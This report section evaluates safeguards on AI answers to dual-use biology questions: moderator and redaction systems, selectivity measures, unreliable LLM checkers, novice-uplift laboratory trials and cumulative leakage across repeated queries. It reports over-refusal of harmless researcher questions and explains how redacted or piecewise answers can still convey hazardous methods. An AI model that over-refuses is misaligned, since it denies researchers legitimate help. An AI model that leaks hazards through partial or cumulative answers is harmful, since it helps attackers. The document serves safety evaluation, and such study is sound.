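Weidener and colleagues counted how often models gave partial answers to biology questions but did not measure what those answers contained. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tried to measure both. In the study, a model drafts an answer to a biology question. A second system, the moderator, then reads the question and the draft and either allows the draft, adds a warning, redacts it or refuses.

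### What the label "redact" records

One of the moderators was a simple program that looked for signs of practical instructions, such as numbered steps, exact numbers and words about optimisation. When it redacted a draft, it deleted numbered steps, exact numbers and bulleted instructions, and replaced certain phrases. The label "redact" therefore means only that these rules ran, so the deleted lines may not have been the hazardous ones and the rest of the answer may still explain the method.

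In an early trial, switching off the detection of numbered steps changed 37.3% of this program's decisions, so it was reacting largely to layout. When it intervened, it left about 75% of the draft's text on average, but the amount of text left is a poor measure of what that text contains.

The other two moderators were language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mahato told them to choose the least restrictive action that would prevent practical help with something dangerous. In the early trial, Gemini made 1,664 valid decisions. It allowed the draft 1,643 times, refused 21 times, and never redacted anything.

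### Separating the provider's refusals from the moderator's

Some questions never reach the moderator because the provider refuses them first. A test that looks only at the final outcome gives the moderator credit for those refusals. To avoid this, Mahato calculated selectivity separately for the provider and for the whole system:

selectivity = share of dual-use questions with an intervention − share of matched harmless questions with an intervention

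An intervention is any outcome other than delivering the draft unchanged, including a refusal by the provider. A system that intervened on every dual-use question and no harmless ones would score 100 points, and one that intervened on both at the same rate would score 0.

Suppose there are 10 dual-use questions and 10 harmless ones. The provider refuses 8 of the dual-use questions and 3 of the harmless ones, and the moderator intervenes on one of the remaining questions of each kind.

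| | Dual-use | Harmless | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50 points |
| Added by the moderator | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 points |
| Whole system | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 50 points |

Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the moderator worked well, although it added nothing.

Mahato's main experiment combined the three moderators with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To pass, a combination had to intervene on at most 20% of ordinary biology research tasks, after allowing for sampling error, and show selectivity clearly above zero on the 47 matched sets of questions from RefusalBench. Two of the six combinations passed, both using Claude Opus 4.5, one with the rule-based program and the other with the Gemini moderator.

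The selectivity of both came from the provider, which refused all 47 dual-use questions and 21 of the 47 harmless ones, a difference of 55.3 points. The rule-based program did not change this difference. The Gemini moderator reduced it by 4.3 points because its output on two harmless questions did not follow the required format, and Mahato's rules counted those failures as interventions.

The provider had refused every dual-use question, so neither moderator received a draft answer to one. The experiment can't show how well they would have handled such drafts.

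With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the provider refused nothing, so the moderators saw all the dual-use drafts. The rule-based program had a selectivity of 2.1 points and the Gemini moderator had 6.4, but neither was clearly above zero. The Claude moderator failed with both models because well over half of its outputs did not follow the required format.

The early trial gives the best evidence that a moderator can help. On drafts from two models whose providers refused nothing, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, the Claude moderator reached 59.6 and 27.7 points. It intervened on at most 3.3% of legitimate test questions. However, Mahato designed this analysis after seeing the data. The same settings lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge by only 5.0 and 2.5 points, although multiple-choice answers contain little to redact.

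Providers other than Anthropic also refuse requests. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on tasks written by 14 experts. In most combinations, the provider's filters accounted for more refusals than the model did. With GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of routine research tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The refusals attributed to a provider can also come from several safeguards. LatchBio, which worked on the benchmark, acknowledges in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that outsiders could not separate the classifiers in these closed systems from other protections.

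A provider's behaviour can also change within weeks. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and July 2026. Gemini's refusal rate on risky biology prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and the provider's filter produced nearly all the refusals in July but none in May. Mahato's 55.3 points may likewise describe only the system Anthropic was running at the time.

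### The burden on legitimate users

Claude Opus 4.5 could pass the main experiment even though its provider refused 21 of 47 harmless RefusalBench questions, because the 20% limit applied to a different set of questions, which were ordinary research tasks. The two passing combinations intervened on only 0.0% and 3.7% of those tasks in the test set. They intervened on 44.7% and 48.9% of the harmless RefusalBench questions, which look much more like dual-use questions.

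Mahato then applied the limit to 104 pairs of harder questions from a dataset called BioCalibrate. According to the dataset's labels, a model should answer one question in each pair and refuse the other. The upper bounds in the table allow for sampling error.

| System | Interventions on harmless questions | Upper bound | Interventions on questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 29.8% | Not calculated | 88.5% |
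| With rule-based program | 29.8% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| With Gemini moderator | 40.4% | 51.8% | 88.5% |

Both combinations failed. No moderator could have met the 20% limit here, because the provider's refusals already exceeded it and a moderator cannot reverse them.

This time, 12 questions that the model should have refused reached the moderators. The rule-based program intervened on three of them without affecting any additional harmless questions. Gemini allowed nine and returned malformed output for the other three, so it did nothing useful with any of them. Its 11 extra interventions on harmless questions were also malformed outputs. Twelve questions are too few to judge either moderator.

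The BioCalibrate labels are open to dispute, because language models wrote many of the questions and no independent experts confirmed which ones a model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 144 harmless prompts written by specialists with doctorates, and most models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%, and the questions they refused were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones. These refusals therefore mainly affect researchers in fields such as virology.

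### Testing the automated checkers

Mahato planned to have language models compare each draft with the delivered answer to find out what a redaction had removed, and first tested these checkers on pairs of answers with a known difference. In most pairs, one answer had an extra sentence containing placeholders, such as an instruction to set an unnamed setting to an unnamed value. The checker scored both answers for six kinds of operational detail, including ordered steps, exact quantities and troubleshooting. In other pairs, Mahato had damaged one of the two, for example by removing the correct answer or adding a contradiction.

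To qualify, a checker had to judge the direction of the change correctly at least 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.1%, o4-mini 40.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 59.4%. No checker scored above 21.8% on its worst type of edit. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed between 13% and 20% of verdicts. Because no checker qualified, Mahato does not claim that any redaction removed content.

In an earlier round with the same three models, the checkers rarely ranked the two answers in the wrong order, but they gave both answers identical scores in 51% to 92% of the pairs that differed by a placeholder sentence. If such a checker finds no difference between a draft and its redacted version, we learn almost nothing about whether the redaction worked.

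However, a checker could reasonably decide that a sentence about an unnamed value adds no operational detail, because it contains no quantity. Mahato acknowledges this problem. In the earlier round, the checkers did much better on the damaged answers, judging the direction correctly more than 80% of the time.

But the same models also did better on placeholder sentences when Mahato changed the question. Another experiment compared six formats, with 1,440 judgments each. In the table, an answer is usable if it follows the required format and gives a verdict. Unusable answers count as wrong in the first column of results.

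| Format | Correct, all judgments | Usable | Correct, usable only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six kinds of detail, numerical scores | 53.3% | 96.0% | 55.5% |
| All six kinds, "more", "less" or "same" | 57.6% | 74.4% | 77.5% |
| One kind, numerical scores | 55.7% | 96.2% | 57.9% |
| One kind, "more", "less" or "same" | 71.7% | 95.6% | 74.9% |
| One kind, numerical scores, with the changed passage quoted | 40.9% | 43.3% | 94.4% |
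| One kind, "more", "less" or "same", with the changed passage quoted | 42.5% | 43.8% | 97.1% |

Asking about one kind of detail at a time helped, as did asking for a comparison instead of a score, and doing both worked best. This may partly explain why the judge in *RedacBench* made few errors on clear cases, since it checked whether one specific fact was present.

Requiring the checker to quote the changed passage lowered overall accuracy because Claude and Gemini usually failed to follow the strict format. When the checkers did follow it, they were nearly always right, and o4-mini got 85–88% of all its judgments right. An earlier test with a simpler quoting format and a second attempt allowed had produced agreement of 88–98%. A provider might therefore get a much better checker just by simplifying the quoting format.

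Even these better results may be too optimistic. Every pair in the format experiment differed by one extra sentence, so a checker that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100%. Mahato included no unchanged pairs or irrelevant additions, which would have exposed such a checker. A real redaction may also replace a detail with a vague phrase of similar length, which is harder to assess than a missing sentence.

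Other research has found similar weaknesses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept health conversations and answers the same but reversed the criterion for grading them, so the verdict should have reversed too. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low rates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising openly harmful content, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A partial answer about a pathogen is probably closer to unsafe advice, because the harm lies in technical details.

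### What expert graders could add

Mahato's single-author study used public benchmarks with fixed questions. The moderators were simple test cases, not the filters used in commercial products. An attempt to repeat the work with another provider failed because the chosen model was unavailable. No experts graded the answers. Mahato completed a "human measurement exercise" under an earlier plan but left it out of the analysis.

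Experts have checked automated graders in other studies. OpenAI compared its grader for long answers about biological threats with a biosecurity expert's judgments and adjusted it in response (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated how usable the harmful content in chemical and biological answers was, and their ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.85). The automated judge ranked the answers in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.63) but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than the experts did, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A provider could use such a judge to compare two redaction methods, but not to decide whether a redacted answer is safe enough to release.

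Expert-written questions do not solve this problem if the scoring is too coarse. Marshall and colleagues score each response only as answered or refused, so an incomplete answer that contains the substance of what the user asked for counts the same as a complete one. The difference matters because *BioDisclose* (2026) reports that models release partial technical information more often than complete procedures.

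In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), participants with little technical training planned simulated attacks, some with a language model and others with only a search engine. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan rated its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The study confirmed a material advantage from the model only for radiological weapons. It did not test redaction, but adding a group that received only redacted answers would show how much help the remaining text gives.

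## How removing a method differs from removing a name

Some differences between a hazardous method and a person's name make redaction look more promising than the privacy figures suggest, and others make it look worse.

### Essential parts and replaceable parts

A single surviving mention reveals a name, but a reader needs every essential part of a method to follow it, so one quantity that slips past a filter may be useless without the rest. If a redactor catches each of 20 essential details 98% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is practically zero. Document-level leakage counts a single miss as a failure, so in this respect it overstates the danger for methods. This does not hold when a redactor fails to recognise a whole passage as hazardous and leaves all of it in.

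But readers can also look up, work out or guess what is missing. Suppose that an answer lacks k essential details and that a reader can supply each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of completing the method is then

q^k

Suppose a novice can supply each missing detail of a method 30% of the time, and a specialist 90% of the time. If five details are removed, the novice has a 0.2% chance of completing the method and the specialist has a 59% chance. Removing ten would still leave the specialist with a 35% chance. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a redaction that stops a novice can barely slow a specialist.

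An attacker can often replace the missing part of a method with something else that works, whereas replacing a patient's name with a different one would not help anyone find the patient. The attacker therefore doesn't need to recover exactly what the redactor removed. This counts against redaction, and it means that tests that score exact recovery of the missing words, as Charpentier and Lison's main test did, would understate the risk for a method.

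Some parts may also be public already, as Howard Morland said of everything in his hydrogen bomb article. Deleting a step that is in every textbook protects nobody and makes the answer less useful to a student. But a part that is neither public nor replaceable, such as the genetic sequence of the new botulinum toxin, can be worth withholding on its own. The share of details removed is therefore a poor measure of protection, because deleting most of them could achieve nothing if the critical one remains, and deleting that one alone could stop nearly everyone.

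Guesses about a method are usually harder to check than guesses about a name, which favours redaction. The agents that named interviewees could compare a candidate with a public profile in minutes. Someone who guesses a missing laboratory step normally has to try it, which takes materials and often days, and a failed attempt may not reveal which guess was wrong.

Software has no such delay, because anyone can run it and see whether it works. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish only part of how these work, in some cases to limit misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built ReproBAIT to test whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited information. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI says it expects agents to get better at this, which could make withholding the rest less effective.

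### A laboratory trial with novices

A redaction can only take away help that the full answer would have given. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much full answers helped people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the web, and the other 76 could use the web with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

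The participants then worked in a real laboratory without human guidance. The work ran for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

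The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the language-model group and five in the web-only group completed all three.

| Outcome | Language models and web | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

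The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The second narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the third passes it (P = 0.025) but leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions. The language-model group also got further within tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

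After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range, 0.74 to 2.62, extends from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

The low completion rates are the trial's main weakness. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the web-only group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is reasonable only if "large" means something like a tripling.

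The trial also differed from a real attempt. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. A determined person could also spend far longer than eight weeks.

No group in the trial received redacted answers, but its results matter for testing redaction. If full answers barely change what novices achieve, redacted answers will barely change it either, and even a redactor that removed nothing would appear to work. A useful test needs readers and tasks for which the full answer clearly helps.

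Test scores are a poor guide to where that is. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), the research organisation where one of the trial's senior authors works. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from a model because they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. They also suspect that participants got less help from the models than they could have. About 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success at cell culture.

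### Practical skill and wrong advice

Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Some laboratory skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Researchers call know-how that is hard to write down or teach "tacit knowledge". If novices mostly lack tacit knowledge, even a text with every detail would not be enough, and imperfect redaction would matter less.

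Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, question whether hands-on skill explains the trial's result. They re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task, in which participants had to choose materials and a procedure before starting practical work. Of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

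However, many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right materials and the right procedure in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the other 31 could not have succeeded no matter how skilled they were, and the transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

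A mistake on paper stopped about half of the people who got as far as requesting materials, even though they could make unlimited attempts and search the web, so withholding a crucial detail might stop a novice too. It would probably be a weaker obstacle than wrong advice, because a visible gap, unlike a confident error, shows the reader what to look for.

If errors in the text held novices back, newer models that make fewer errors will help them more, and a redactor will have more to remove. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The mid-2025 models also did much worse on poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask.

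Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs months to years to learn to adapt a procedure to new conditions, and years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They believe the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it.

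Their estimates come from their team's laboratory experience, and the trial only partly supports them. More than half of the web-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks in eight weeks. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that professional researchers also find AI less helpful in the laboratory than elsewhere.

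Experts could put some tacit knowledge into words if asked, and troubleshooting advice is often of this kind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates current models as up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. A redactor that deletes steps and quantities but leaves troubleshooting advice could therefore leave the part a novice would find hardest to get elsewhere.

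### Later trials and newer models

The models in Hong and colleagues' trial are much less capable than today's. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic does not think it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company holds this assessment of its own model "with some uncertainty", and the assessment does not measure what people achieved in a laboratory.

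Trials of written plans have found larger effects than Hong and colleagues did. AISI reports that non-experts who used language models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had, making them 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Transformer also quotes AISI as finding in internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. Those studies are closer to the question Hong and colleagues asked, but AISI has published less about them.

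*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found large gains on computer-based biology tasks. The participants were 10 people without a science background and 47 with a technical one. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that safeguards may be weak in ordinary use, although the finding relies on participants' reports rather than a check of what the models withheld.

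The AI company Reflection describes a more recent trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, some with Reflection's Beam model and others with Kimi K3. Graders then checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong for a small trial without statistically significant results. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

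Evidence from cybersecurity may be a better guide to the effect of partial answers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. Most differences between working with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest series, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training.

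AI helped novices most with the first questions in each series. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Redaction that leaves a safe partial answer typically keeps the overview and removes the later detail. This would withhold what an advanced attacker needs but, if they are right, still give beginners the help that made the most difference to them.

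The main benefit for experts may be saving time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic on tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which teams of specialists had 16 hours to complete a difficult assignment. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. But no report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which technical details mattered.

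An expert given a redacted answer would presumably lose some of that time but could still fill many of the gaps. Experts may also be the readers who matter most. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that these people were scientists. Five cases are too few to show who is likely to misuse a model, and the research may have had a legitimate purpose. But a redaction that works only on novices would have done little to hinder the users in cases like these.

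### Repeated questions

Readers may later bring better tools to a released document, but it will never contain more than it did at release. A model can give a new answer each time a user rewords a request or asks a follow-up question. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals delayed them but did not end the conversation.

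Users can question a model repeatedly, which makes redaction less reliable, but the provider can also see what they ask, close their accounts, or correct the model the next day. A publisher has less control after release, as when the Justice Department could not recall files that readers had already saved. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download also gives up this control.

The best-understood way to limit what many answers reveal together is differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics about people. Software adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would have been nearly as likely if any one person's record had been missing. The privacy loss, written ε, sets how near. For every possible answer,

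P(answer with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without the record)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A reader who is trying to guess whether the record is there can therefore shift the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so a reader who starts at 50% can reach at most 52.5%.

If the software adds fresh noise to each answer, the factors multiply and the privacy losses add up. This is the composition rule:

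total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

Twenty answers with a privacy loss of 0.1 each have a combined bound of 2, so together they could change the odds a reader gives a guess by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The table shows how far this could move the guess.

| Answers | Combined bound | Odds shift by up to | A 50% guess becomes at most | A 1% guess becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
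| 20 | 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,000 times | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and real answers may reveal much less. But the limits hold no matter what the reader already knows or how good their tools are. The organisation that holds the data can also cap the total in advance and stop answering when it reaches the cap.

Ordinary text redaction has no such bound. Deleting words adds no measured noise, so individual answers have no ε that could be added up over twenty answers. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) found that answers judged safe individually can together convey restricted information.

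AI providers cannot rely on differential privacy to remove hazardous methods, because it hides only what depends on a single person's record. It is designed to let readers learn facts that would be true without that record. For example, a study could use it to publish the finding that smoking causes cancer without revealing whether a particular patient smoked. A method described in many books is more like the finding than the patient's record, so a model trained with differential privacy could still explain it.

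Without a bound on what a user can learn from a series of answers, a provider has to test the series as a whole. Even Uppaal and colleagues' five-wording test graded each answer separately, so it would miss answers that were safe individually but hazardous together.
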